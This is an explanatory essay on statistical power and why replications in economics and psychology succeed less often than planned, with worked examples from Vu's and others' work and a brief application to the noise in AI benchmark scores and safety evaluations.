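# Intended and realised power: what replication failures in economics and psychology imply for AI capability and safety evaluations

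## Statistical power, replication and benchmark scores

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find an effect that really exists. Researchers who replicate an earlier study, repeating it with new data, normally make the replication large enough to have high power. In the 2010s, two large projects replicated published experiments, and both succeeded much less often than planned. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) reports 18 replications with an average planned power of 92%, of which 11 (61%) again found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the same average planned power for replications in psychology. If every original effect were real and accurately estimated, about 89 of the 97 positive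 findings should have replicated, but only 35 (36%) did.

More recent replications have also succeeded less often than their planned power implied. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims with a median planned power of 99.6%, and about 55% of the claims replicated. A commentary on that project, *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, objects that nobody can call such a rate low without first saying what rate would be acceptable. That seems fair. Planned power seems the natural benchmark, since a team that plans for 92% power should succeed about 92% of the time. *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?* (Vu, 2023) attributes much of the shortfall in earlier projects to how the teams chose their sample sizes. They treated the original estimates as the true effects, so the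 replications never had 92% power. Most readers have instead taken the shortfall as a sign that the original findings were false or inflated.

Results about artificial intelligence could fail to reproduce for the same reason. Developers and outside testers regularly publish findings that one model scores higher or is safer than another, and other people repeat those tests or rely on them. Such a finding could fail the second time because of several faults, each with a different remedy. The team repeating the test may have planned it badly, which is the problem Vu describes. The original comparison may have used too little data. Or the test may have a flaw that more data would not fix, for example because a model saw the questions during its training. Distinguishing these faults requires a few ideas from statistics.

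### Estimates, noise and significance

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), a paper on experiments with language software, gives a simple example. An experimenter wants to compare two dialogue systems, A and B. Of all the people who might use them, 65% prefer B, but the experimenter doesn't know this and can only ask a sample.

The true effect here is B's 15-percentage-point lead over an even split. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend thinking of a true effect as whatever an infinitely large sample would show. This definition is also useful because it makes researchers say which population they have in mind. A real sample gives only an estimate, which is the true effect plus sampling noise. In samples of 100 people, 65 will prefer B on average, but the number in any one sample might be 59 or 71.

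The standard error measures how large that noise typically is. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With an even split and 100 people, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With 25 people it is 10 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

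A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no true effect. If people had no preference between A and B, then in about 95% of samples of 100, between roughly 40% and 60% would choose A. This range is 1.96 standard errors either side of 50%. Statisticians call a result outside it significant at the 5% level. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero.

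With a 5% significance threshold, more than 5% of significant findings can be false. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) illustrates this with a thousand imaginary drug trials. Suppose 100 of the drugs work and the trials detect 80 of those. The other 900 do nothing, but 5% of them, or 45, come out significant by chance. Then 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false.

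### Power

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real. In the example, 65% of the population prefers B. With 100 people, the result is significant in B's favour if at least 61 choose B, and Card and colleagues put the chance of a significant result at over 80%. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must choose B, and the chance falls to about 30%, so about 70% of studies that size would miss the preference.

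Power depends mainly on the size of the true effect, the noise in each observation and the sample size. A larger effect raises power by putting the typical result further beyond the significance threshold. Less noise or a larger sample raises it by moving that threshold closer to zero. The choice of test and significance level also matters, but researchers rarely vary those much. With those fixed, power depends on the size of the true effect measured in standard errors. At 2.8 standard errors, power is 80%, the level that many fields treat as the minimum. At 2 standard errors it is 50%, and at 1 it is 17%.

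A researcher can choose the sample size and can often reduce the noise, but doesn't know the true effect, which the study is meant to estimate. Every power calculation therefore requires a guess about that effect, and a bad guess makes the calculation unreliable even if the rest is done carefully.

Low power also increases the share of significant results that are false. If Colquhoun's hypothetical trials had 20% power, they would detect only 20 of the 100 working drugs but still produce 45 false positives, so more than two thirds of the significant results would be false.

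### Why a significant result from a weak study overstates the effect

With 25 people, a significant result in B's favour needs at least 72% of the votes. The true share is 65%, so every such result overstates B's support, even if the experimenter is honest. On average, the significant samples of 25 show about 76% preferring B, which is 26 points above an even split, when the true margin is 15. With 100 people the threshold is 61%, which is below the true share, so the test excludes only the lowest results. The significant ones average between 66% and 67%.

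Statisticians call this overstatement exaggeration, the winner's curse or Type M error (M for magnitude). It comes from looking only at statistically significant results. The estimates from all the samples of 25, taken together, are unbiased. The table shows how exaggeration varies with power for an unbiased estimate with normally distributed noise. The powers and the final exaggeration factor come from Gelman and Carlin, and the other three factors follow from the same assumptions.

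| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10% | about 3.7 times |
| 1 | 17% | about 2.5 times |
| 2 | 50% | about 1.4 times |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.12 times |

Colquhoun found a similar pattern by simulating 100,000 experiments at a time. Significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 1.14 at 78% power, about 1.4 at 46% and about 1.8 at 22%.

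Small samples also exaggerate effects in real data. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* compares small samples drawn from a large set of brain recordings with the full set. With samples of 30, average power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full data.

Outside knowledge is sometimes enough to show that a study was too small to give a reliable estimate. Gelman and Carlin re-examined a published finding, from a survey of 2,972 people, that the most attractive parents had more daughters. Girls made up 56% of their first-born children, against 48% for other parents. The standard error was 3.3 points, so only a difference of more than about 6.5 points could reach significance, but research on sex ratios at birth mostly finds differences of around 1 point. If the true difference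 were 1 point, a significant estimate from this survey would be eight times too large on average, and about one time in five it would be in the wrong direction.

A significant result is not evidence that a study had high power, and significance in a weak study does not show that the effect is strong. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains that in a small, noisy study, noise often pushes the result over the significance threshold. Loken and Gelman named the mistake of inferring a strong effect from such a result the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy.

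### Benchmark scores and safety evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is its average mark. If each answer is either right or wrong, the score is the share of answers that are right, and the standard error given above applies, with questions in place of people. A "gain" is the difference between two scores, such as those of a new model and an old one. It is also an estimate if the questions stand in for a larger set that the benchmark's makers might have written, and few people care only about the questions that were used.

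When two models answer the same questions, the noise in the measured gain comes only from questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Card and colleagues work through a case with 500 questions and a true gain of 2 points. The two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions, only the new model is right on 6%, and only the old one is right on 4%. The standard error of the gain is about 1.4 points, so a true gain of 2 points is too close to zero to detect reliably, and the power of the comparison is about 25%. The gains that do reach significance average around 4 points, nearly double the true gain.

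Power would be higher with more questions, a larger true gain or more agreement between the models. Increasing the number of questions from 500 to 2,000 halves the standard error, raises power to nearly 80% and reduces the exaggeration to a factor of about 1.1. With 500 questions, power would be similar if the true gain were 4 points or if the models agreed on 97.5% of the questions, but the experimenter has real control only over the number of questions.

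Safety evaluations test for harmful behaviour or for abilities that could do serious damage. Some report a rate of harmful outputs, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model goes along with. This rate is also an average of ones and zeros, and the difference between two models' rates has a standard error, just as a capability gain does. Others report whether a model succeeded at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network built for the test. If low power causes an evaluation to miss a harm, the result looks reassuring, whereas a missed capability gain disappoints the developer who hoped for it.

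### Original, intended and realised power

Replicating a finding involves three kinds of statistical power, and most of the confusion about replication rates comes from conflating them. Original power is the power of the first study. Intended power is the power the replication's planners aim for, usually 80% or 90%. Realised power is the power the replication actually has, which nobody knows because it depends on the unknown true effect.

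The two dialogue systems show how much intended and realised power can differ. Suppose a first team asks 25 people which system they prefer, and 19 of them (76%) choose B. This result is significant, and 76% is about average for a significant result from a study this small, which had about 30% power. A second team wants to repeat the study with 90% power. It assumes that 76% is the true rate of preference for B, which makes 35 people enough, so it asks that many.

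The true share is still 65%. With 35 people, B needs at least 24 votes for a significant result, and the chance of getting them is about 40%. The intended power was 90%, and the realised power is less than half that. The replication is more likely to fail than succeed, even though the preference is real, the first team reported its result honestly, and the second team used a larger sample. To have 90% power against the true 65%, the second team would have needed to ask a little over 110 people.

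## Why replications have less power than planned

In the dialogue-system example, the second team's replication was too small because the first team had overestimated B's lead. Other first teams would have underestimated it, and anyone replicating their work would have asked more people than necessary. Vu showed that these errors don't cancel out over many replications. If each replication is planned for 90% power, average realised power is below 90% even when the original estimates are right on average, and far below when the original studies were weak.

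### The common power rule

Replication teams usually choose the sample size that would give the intended power if the true effect equalled the original estimate. Vu calls this the common power rule.

Suppose the target is 90%. A result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 10% of samples, noise pushes the estimate more than 1.28 standard errors below the true effect. The true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors from zero for the estimate to clear the threshold in the other 90%. The team doesn't know the true effect, so it puts the original estimate, *x*, in its place and aims for

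replication standard error = |*x*| / 3.242.

For a target of 80% the divisor is 2.80. For 92%, the average target in the economics and psychology projects, it is 3.37.

In practice teams choose a sample size, which comes to the same thing. If the original study had *N* participants and a standard error of *s*, the replication needs

*N* × (3.242 × *s* / |*x*|)²

participants. (Vu's 2022 drafts omit the square, and the 2023 draft includes it.) An original estimate that was barely significant, at 1.96 standard errors from zero, calls for a replication with 2.7 times as many participants. An estimate 3.24 standard errors from zero calls for the same number, and one 5 standard errors from zero for only 42% as many. The more impressive the original result, the smaller the replication.

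Camerer and colleagues and the Open Science Collaboration both used this rule. It was also the most common method in a review of 108 psychology replications that Vu cites, Anderson and Maxwell's *Addressing the "Replication Crisis"* (2017). Anderson and Maxwell warned that the method ignores uncertainty in the original estimate and the effect of publication bias, so a psychologist who uses it to plan for 80% power may have less.

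### Why overestimates and underestimates don't cancel

Call the true effect θ, and suppose that both it and the original estimate are positive. Under the common power rule with a 90% target, the replication's realised power is

Φ(3.242 × θ / *x* − 1.96),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. Realised power therefore depends only on the ratio of the original estimate to the true effect. The table shows some values.

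| Original estimate, relative to the true effect | Replication size, relative to the size needed | Realised power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 1.8 times | 99% |
| 1 | the same | 90% |
| 1.25 | 0.64 times | 74% |
| 1.5 | 0.44 times | 58% |
| 2 | 0.25 times | 37% |

An original estimate that is 25% too low raises a replication's realised power 9 points above the planned level, while one that is 25% too high lowers it by 16 points. A project with one replication of each kind would have average power of 86%, even though the original estimates were right on average. With errors of 50% in each direction, average power would be 79%.

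Most of the asymmetry arises because power can't exceed 100%. A team aiming for 90% can gain at most 10 points from an oversized replication but can lose far more from one that is too small. Around the true effect, the curve relating power to the original estimate is concave, so power falls more and more steeply as the estimate grows. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave curve's values at several points is lower than its value at the average point. Here the average point is the true effect, where power is exactly 90%, so average power is below 90%.

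With a 90% target, the curve is concave only until the original estimate reaches about 1.2 times the true effect, where power has dropped to 77%. Beyond that, the curve flattens out and power approaches 2.5% as the overestimate grows. Vu therefore describes the curve as only *locally* concave, and applying Jensen's inequality directly isn't enough to prove the general result.

How much power a replication loses depends on how far original estimates typically fall from the true effect, which depends on the original study's power. In a study with 99% power, the standard error is less than a quarter of the true effect, so estimates are rarely off by 50% or more. With 33% power, the standard error is about two thirds of the true effect, and errors that large are common.

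### A worked example

*Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Selective Publication?* (Vu 2022), an earlier draft of the same paper, gives the example of a new drug whose true effect on health is 2.5 times the standard error of each original study. Many teams study the drug independently and honestly, and their estimates scatter around the true effect. Each study has a 71% chance of finding a significant benefit. Other researchers then replicate the significant findings, using the common power rule with a 90% target.

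On average, 77% of these replications succeed. The significant original estimates average 2.99, about 20% above the true effect of 2.5, so many of the replications are too small. Power would fall short even without this exaggeration. If researchers replicated every original study, including those with insignificant results, the original estimates would be unbiased, averaging exactly 2.5, but the same formula would give average power of about 83%, still 7 points below the target.

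The shortfall is much larger for weaker original studies. Vu calculates that if the original had 33% power, a replication planned for 90% power has about a 50% chance of success. Such low power is common according to the estimates Vu cites, in which median power is 36% in psychology, 18% in neuroscience and 18% or less in empirical economics. If there is no true effect, the replication has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the original direction, whatever its sample size.

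### Selection on significance and wrong signs

Vu distinguishes the curvature of the power function from two other causes of the shortfall, one of which is selection on significance. The replication rate includes only significant original findings, which exaggerate the true effect, so replication teams that base their sample sizes on those findings tend to recruit too few people.

Replications also have less power than planned because some significant original estimates have the wrong sign. If a drug is slightly beneficial but a study finds by chance that it does statistically significant harm, a "successful" replication would have to find significant harm too, which has a probability below 2.5%. In the model that Vu fitted to the original studies, about 3% of significant results in experimental economics and 5% in psychology have the wrong sign.

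Vu then used the fitted distribution of true effects in each field to split the predicted gap between the target and the replication rate into these parts, shown in percentage points.

| Source of the gap | Economics | Psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Concavity of the power curve | 29.2 | 36.4 |
| Wrong-sign estimates | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Selection on significance | 1.0 | −1.9 |
| Total | 32.0 | 37.5 |

By this accounting, concavity explains 91% of the predicted gap in economics and 97% in psychology. Selection on significance explains almost none of it, and in psychology it slightly raises the replication rate.

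That last result can hold, even though significant results exaggerate effects so much, because of what Vu compares. The concavity figure averages over all the studies that researchers run, published or not, except those whose estimates have the wrong sign. Many of these studies look for tiny effects. Across all of them, the average true effect is only 1.4 standard errors in economics and 1.1 in psychology, compared with 2.9 and 2.4 among published significant results. Restricting attention to significant results inflates the estimate for any given true effect, which lowers realised power, but it also screens out many of the studies with tiny true effects, which raises average power. Across a whole field, these two changes in power nearly cancel.

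There is no such offset for a single study with a given true effect. Selection on significance accounts for about half of the 13-point shortfall in the drug example, and for about 70% of the 40-point shortfall when original power is 33%. So I think the decomposition is easy to misread.

It describes a whole field. A team planning to replicate one significant result should worry about the winner's curse at least as much as the shape of the power curve.

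Vu's emphasis shifted as the paper developed, though the main findings barely changed. In the first draft, *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?*, Vu (2022) listed selection on significance first among the three causes. In the October 2022 draft, Vu called non-linearity the most important, and the abstract of a later version describes it as the main mechanism. The *Journal of Econometrics* published the paper in 2024.

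### The general result and the 80% target

Vu's proposition is that, under the common power rule, the expected replication rate is below the intended power. It holds for any mixture of true effects and standard errors in the original studies, given these conditions:

- Original and replication estimates have normally distributed noise, and both studies measure the same true effect.
- Journals may favour larger significant results over smaller ones, but not the reverse, and they treat positive and negative results alike. They can treat insignificant results in any way at all.
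- Replicators choose at random among the published significant results.
- The intended power is at least 83.14%.

Vu also defines every true effect as positive, which is harmless because the direction of an effect is arbitrary when studies ask different questions. Vu assumes that nobody manipulates data and that the replications copy the original designs perfectly, but the replications still have less power than planned.

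The 83.14% figure comes from a step in the proof where Vu separates original estimates near the true effect from those further away. For a 90% target, the nearer group runs from 0.64 to 1.36 times the true effect. The 2023 draft treats the curve of replication power against the original estimate as concave throughout this range, but concavity ends at about 1.2 times the true effect. The conclusion still holds, because the curve never rises above its tangent at the true effect within the range. Without selection, the estimates in the range average out at the true effect, so their average power is below the target. Selection doesn't raise that average, because it shifts weight towards larger estimates, which lead to smaller replications.

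Power is at most 100% for estimates below this range and at most 66.28%, the level at the top of the range, for estimates above it. Significant estimates above the range are at least as common as those below it, so average power outside the range is at most 83.14%, the midpoint of the two limits. If the target is at least 83.14%, average power across all the estimates must be below the target.

The proposition therefore doesn't cover the customary 80% target. This matters because the Open Science Collaboration told its teams to aim for at least 80%, although most aimed higher. But the condition comes from a rough upper bound used in the proof, so power may still fall short of the target when the condition isn't met. The table applies Vu's formula to significant original results at several true effects.

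| True effect, in original standard errors | Original power | Average realised power, 80% target | Average realised power, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 17% | 21% | 27% |
| 1.52 | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 1.96 | 50% | 54% | 66% |
| 2.48 | 70% | 67% | 77% |
| 2.80 | 80% | 71% | 81% |
| 3.24 | 90% | 75% | 84% |
| 4.29 | 99% | 78% | 87% |

Realised power is below 80% in every row, and the gap is about as large as for the 90% target. With an 80% target, the curve is still concave at the true effect. It is convex there only for targets below about 77%, and replications of very precise original studies would then have slightly *more* power than planned.

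Simonsohn (2013) examined the 80% case nine years before Vu's first draft, in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, by simulating replications planned around published estimates. If the original studies had 50% power, replications planned for 80% power had 51% on average. Even if every original study had 80% power, one in five replications planned for 80% would have less than 50%. The normal approximation behind the table gives slightly higher power, with an average of 54% in the first case and about one in seven replications below 50% in the second.

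Simonsohn also considered that a replicator might blame a failed replication on the original author for running an underpowered study. But the author may have planned for 80% power and overestimated the effect, which is hard to hold against someone who ran the study to measure it. We also run replications to learn something, and we learn little from an underpowered one, whoever is to blame.

### Planning for a fraction of the original estimate

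Some later projects tried to allow for exaggeration by planning to detect a smaller effect than the original study reported. Vu calls this the fractional power rule. For a 90% target, it sets

replication standard error = *f* × |*x*| / 3.242,

where *f* is the chosen fraction. Planning for 75% of the original estimate takes 1.8 times as many participants as the common power rule, and planning for 50% takes four times as many.

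In 2018, Camerer and colleagues published replications of social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The replication teams first collected enough data to detect an effect 75% as large as the original with 90% power. If the result wasn't significant, they collected more data until the combined sample was large enough to detect an effect 50% as large as the original, again with 90% power.

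The fractional rule raises realised power but doesn't make it predictable. Vu shows that with a fraction of 75% and a 90% target, the expected replication rate can range from 2.5% to 99%, depending on the original study's power. Applying the formula to original studies with significant results gives realised power of about 72% if the original had 33% power, 85% if it had 50%, and 92% if it had 70%. Realised power is therefore below the target when the original study was weak and above it when the original was strong. With a fraction of 50%, realised power is about 94% when original power was 33%, but only about 74% when it was 17%.

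A fixed discount is right for only one level of original power, and nobody knows the original power. A replication rate of 85% under this rule could therefore reflect mediocre original studies or a problem with strong ones. Under the common power rule, researchers at least know whether to expect a rate above or below the target.

Larger samples also cost more money, and the cost is greatest when the original finding was false. According to a calculation on Data Colada, the research-methods blog that published Simonsohn's post, the two-stage design uses about 12 times as many participants per group as the original study when the original was a false positive. A false positive is usually only just significant, so the formula gives a large first sample. The first stage will then usually show no effect, which triggers the second stage.

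### Why suppressing null results doesn't change the replication rate

In a 2016 *Nature* survey that Vu cites, over 90% of researchers said selective reporting contributes to irreproducible research. The usual argument is that if journals publish significant results and reject null ones, many published findings will be flukes that fail to replicate.

Vu's drug example shows what is wrong with this argument. Vu considers three publishing regimes. In the first, journals publish every study of the drug; in the second, they publish only the significant ones; and in the third, they are five times as likely to publish an insignificant result as a significant one. The average published estimate is 2.50 in the first regime, 2.99 in the second and 1.87 in the third, but the replication rate is 77% in all three.

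This is because the replication rate includes only significant original results. Publishing more insignificant results doesn't change the distribution of significant estimates, which average 2.99 in each regime. Vu proves this for any planning rule that depends on the original estimate, its standard error and the power target, including the fractional rule.

Simonsohn attributed the overestimates to publication bias, arguing that published estimates are too high because only significant results get published. In Vu's model, replications of significant results would be just as underpowered if journals published everything, because selecting only significant results already selects overestimates. The practical warning is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Publishing null results would make the literature less biased, but in Vu's model it would not change the replication rate.

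Vu extends Andrews and Kasy's 2019 model of selective publication. Andrews and Kasy had already given examples in which the replication rate could take almost any value, however selective the journals were, depending on the true effects that researchers studied. Vu showed that suppressing null results has no effect on the replication rate when the set of studies is fixed, and that the common power rule pushes the rate below target whatever studies the set contains.

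The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the set of studies is fixed. If null results are hard to publish, researchers have a reason to try different analyses until one is significant, or to adjust one that narrowly misses the threshold. They may also choose different questions. Any of these would change which significant findings exist, and so could change how many replicate. Vu acknowledges this limitation, which seems to me serious because people who blame selective publication often have this behaviour in mind.

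The replication rate also changes if journals prefer results significant at the 1% level to those significant only at the 5% level, because this preference changes the mix of significant original results.

The result also does not hold for measures of replication that count null originals. One such measure tests whether the original and replication estimates differ by more than their combined noise would explain. In Vu's simulations, which applied it to significant and insignificant originals together, the share of consistent pairs was low when journals heavily suppressed null results and rose to about 95% when they published everything. Another common measure checks whether the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with its data, contains the original estimate. Scores on this measure moved in the wrong direction, getting worse as journals published more null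 results, because more of the originals then had small true effects.

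## How much of the replication shortfall in economics and psychology this explains

The common power rule lowers the replication rate below its target by an amount that depends on the power of the original studies. To measure the gap, Vu estimated the true effects studied in each field and calculated the replication rate those effects would produce. Vu then compared this prediction with the rate that each of three large projects obtained.

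### The three projects

For the economics project, Camerer and colleagues reran all 18 between-subjects laboratory experiments (in which each participant sees only one condition) that the *American Economic Review* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published between 2011 and 2014. They aimed for at least 90% power in each replication.

The Open Science Collaboration replicated 100 psychology studies from the 2008 issues of three journals. Vu's analysis covers the 73 whose results fit the model's assumption of normally distributed noise. In this subset, 34.8% of the positive findings replicated, close to the 36% for the whole project.

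The social science project (Camerer et al., 2018) covered 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015. It used the fractional rule in two stages. Twelve findings (57.1%) replicated in the first stage and 13 (62%) by the end of the second. Vu predicts only the first-stage rate, because the replication team mistakenly put a study that had already replicated through the second stage.

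### Predicting replication rates from the original studies

Vu based the predictions on the original results, without using data from the replications. Because journals prefer significant findings, the original results are a biased sample of the studies that researchers run. To estimate what the full set looks like, Vu used a method from Andrews and Kasy that assumes a study's precision is unrelated to the size of the effect it investigates. Under that assumption, if journals published everything, the results of imprecise studies would differ from those of precise ones only in having more noise. Departures from that pattern indicate which results are missing. In economics, Vu estimated that a result with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 was about 26 times less likely than a significant one to be published and enter the replication project.

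Vu used the full distribution to simulate a million studies for each field, each with a true effect, a standard error and a noisy estimate. Vu kept the studies that would have passed the publication filter, simulated a replication of each significant one at the size the project's own rule required, and counted the successes. In these fitted models, the significant original studies had average power of only 55% in economics and 49% in psychology.

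The table compares the predictions with the projects' results. It also gives the relative effect size, which is the replication's effect divided by the original's, averaged over studies.

| | Economics | Psychology | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended power | 92% | 92% | no single target |
| Predicted replication rate | 60.0% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Observed replication rate | 61.1% | 34.8% | 57.1% |
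| Standard error of the predicted rate | 12.2 points | 5.4 points | 13.4 points |
| Predicted relative effect size | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Observed relative effect size | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

In economics, the model predicts 10.8 successes out of 18, and the team got 11. The social science prediction is also within one study of the result. In psychology, the target rate was 92%, the observed rate was 34.8%, and the model predicts 54.5%. The model therefore accounts for 37.5 points of the 57.2-point gap, or 66%, which is why Vu says that problems with power calculations explain two thirds of it. These predictions treat every replication in a project as having the same intended power. When Vu let intended power vary as it did in practice, the predicted rate in psychology fell to 52.2%, which raises the explained share to 70%.

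Effect sizes are a separate check because they don't depend on how the replications were planned. A larger replication gives a less noisy estimate, but estimates average out to the true effect at any sample size. In Vu's model, replication effects are smaller than the originals only because statistically significant original estimates exaggerate the true effect.

That exaggeration accounts for most of the shrinkage in economics and social science. In psychology, effects shrank by 63% on average, but the model predicts only 36%. The replication effects were therefore about 40% smaller than the model predicts after allowing for the winner's curse. Bad sample-size planning can't have caused this extra shrinkage, so something else must have inflated the original effects or weakened the replication effects.

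### How much a close match proves

The economics prediction is too imprecise to test the model well. It has a standard error of 12 points, and the observed rate, measured on only 18 replications, has a standard error of about 11 points. Given both errors, a test at the 5% level could not have rejected the model for any observed rate between roughly 27% and 93%. The shortfall itself is real, since 11 or fewer successes would occur only about 0.3% of the time if each replication had 92% power. But other problems could have lowered the rate by 20 points without the test detecting them. Vu acknowledges that failing to reject the model does not make it true.

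The social science test would also have been hard to fail, so passing it is only weak support for the model. The psychology test has the most data and the most precise prediction, which made it the most likely to expose a problem, and the model fails it. The predicted and observed rates differ by 19.7 points, or about 2.5 standard errors after allowing for noise in both.

The predictions also depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of true effects. Vu used a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Its shape parameter determines whether the effects cluster near zero (below 1) or peak at a larger value (above 1). The economics estimate is 1.43 with a standard error of 1.28, which is too imprecise to tell which case holds.

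Other models make different assumptions. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* argues that nobody can interpret psychology's 36% replication rate without a formal model, and sketches one in which half of the original experiments test a true effect of medium size and the other half test for an effect that doesn't exist. In Vu's gamma distribution, some true effects are very small, but none is exactly zero.

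In *Testing for Underpowered Literatures*, Faridani (2026) criticises both assumptions behind this kind of estimate. Assumptions about the shape of the distribution are almost impossible to check. Independence between effects and standard errors is doubtful because researchers often know something about the effect they are looking for. For example, an economist who expects a small effect may recruit more people, so that small effects occur with small standard errors.

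Faridani's method makes no assumption about the distribution of true effects. Applied to randomised trials in leading economics journals, it implies that doubling every sample would have raised average power by only 7.2 percentage points. The gain would have been 17.8 points if every trial had 80% power, and about 29 points if every trial had 50% power. The small gain suggests that many of these tests involve effects that are either large enough to detect already or too close to zero for twice the data to help much. Field trials differ from the laboratory experiments that Camerer and colleagues replicated, so this doesn't contradict Vu's economics result. But it suggests that low average power can come from a mixture of strong and negligible effects, in which case modestly larger studies would do little to raise it.

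### Findings that only just reach significance

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) uses the same fitted distributions to estimate how likely a published finding with a given p-value is to be significant in the same direction in a replication of the same size.

A finding with a p-value of 0.05 has an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero. If that estimate were exactly right, a replication of the same size would succeed half the time. The actual chance is lower because many just-significant findings combine a small true effect with favourable noise. Vu and Faridani average the replication's power over all the true effects that could have produced the estimate, weighting each effect by how common it is in the field and how likely it is to produce that estimate.

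| Original p-value | Economics | Psychology | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

In economics, an 80% chance of replication requires an original p-value of about 0.00006, and only 3 of the 18 original findings had one that low. Lowering the p-value from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the chance of replication by only 3 to 6 percentage points, so meeting the conventional 5% threshold makes little difference.

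These figures are lower than the projects' replication rates partly because many original findings had much smaller p-values and because the projects generally used larger samples than the original studies. Vu and Faridani estimate that the projects' sample-size rules raised replication rates by 30% to 36% (in relative terms) over what replications the same size as the original studies would have achieved.

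To check the method, Vu and Faridani compared its forecasts with those of prediction markets, in which academics had bet on the outcomes before the replications took place. Both kinds of forecast were available for 70 studies, and for this comparison the model used the projects' actual sample-size rules. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and forecasting 50% for every study would score 0.25.

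| Forecast | Economics | Psychology | Social science | Combined, with equal weight for each field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 0.188 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.216 |
| Prediction market | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.190 | 0.220 |

The model and the markets nearly tied, with a difference of 0.004 on 70 studies, although Vu and Faridani describe the model as outperforming the markets. The model did better in economics, the markets did better in social science, and neither did much better than chance in psychology. The model's result is still notable because it used only the test statistics, while the traders could read the papers and consider the authors' reputations. The markets also overestimated how often studies would replicate overall, though the evidence for this is marginal (p = 0.084).

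### What a failed replication shows

If even real effects often fail to replicate, a failed replication isn't strong evidence that an effect is absent. To quantify this, Vu and Faridani call an effect "near-null" if a replication of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of finding it, which means the true effect is smaller than about 0.3 standard errors.

In economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near-null. A near-null effect fails a same-sized replication about 96% of the time, but 75% of all findings with that p-value would fail too. The chance of a near-null effect after a failed replication is therefore

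0.16 × 0.96 / 0.75 ≈ 0.20.

Vu and Faridani's unrounded figures give 21%. A successful replication is much more informative than a failed one. It cuts the probability that the effect is near-null from 16% to 2%, because near-null effects replicate at most 5% of the time, compared with 25% for all findings with that p-value.

This asymmetry applies to replications of the same size as the original. Larger replications make both outcomes more informative, and Vu and Faridani recommend the largest sample that a team can afford. The definition of near-null depends on the original study's precision, so an effect of the same practical importance could count as near-null in a small study but not in a large one.

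The figures are much worse in social science, where a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 76% chance of being near-null before anyone replicates it. That chance rises to 82% after a failed replication and falls to 21% after a successful one. So the close match between Vu's prediction and the social science replication rate does not show that the original findings were sound. In the fitted model, many replications fail because the true effect is too small for any affordable sample to detect. The replications can therefore have had too little power even if many of the findings were close to worthless. Calling those findings false would be wrong only in the narrow sense that the model contains no effects of exactly zero.

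### P-hacking

The best-known rival explanation is p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses or measures until one gives a significant result. If a researcher runs ten independent tests where no effect exists, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. A finding produced this way has a 2.5% chance of replicating in the same direction, however large the replication.

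Vu replies that a model without p-hacking already predicts the replication rates in economics and social science. Vu also cites studies that found relatively little p-hacking in laboratory experiments, perhaps because experimenters have fewer choices than people analysing existing data. For psychology, Vu accepts that p-hacking may explain some of the shortfall that the model does not.

The model's success is weaker evidence against p-hacking than it seems, because p-hacking would also have affected the data Vu used to fit it. P-hacked results tend to have p-values just below 0.05. A model that leaves out p-hacking can fit a cluster of such results only through other features, such as small true effects or selective publication. If its estimates of the true effects are small, it will correctly predict that many findings fail to replicate, but it will attribute failures caused by p-hacking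 to low power.

Vu and Faridani also argue that nudging a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 can't explain much of the shortfall, because findings with those two p-values are almost equally likely to replicate. This is convincing for small nudges, and they limit the claim to those. It doesn't cover a researcher who turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0.04 by searching through many analyses.

The other argument compares research designs in economics. Earlier work found more p-hacking in studies using instrumental variables, a technique for inferring causes from observational data, than in randomised trials. Yet Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 34% chance of replicating if it comes from a randomised trial, and a 43% to 50% chance if it comes from an observational design such as instrumental variables. They attribute the difference to the larger samples in observational research.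 But the replications are hypothetical, and Vu and Faridani take the reported results at face value. Heavy p-hacking would make a literature look more replicable than it is, so the comparison can't show that p-hacking does little harm.

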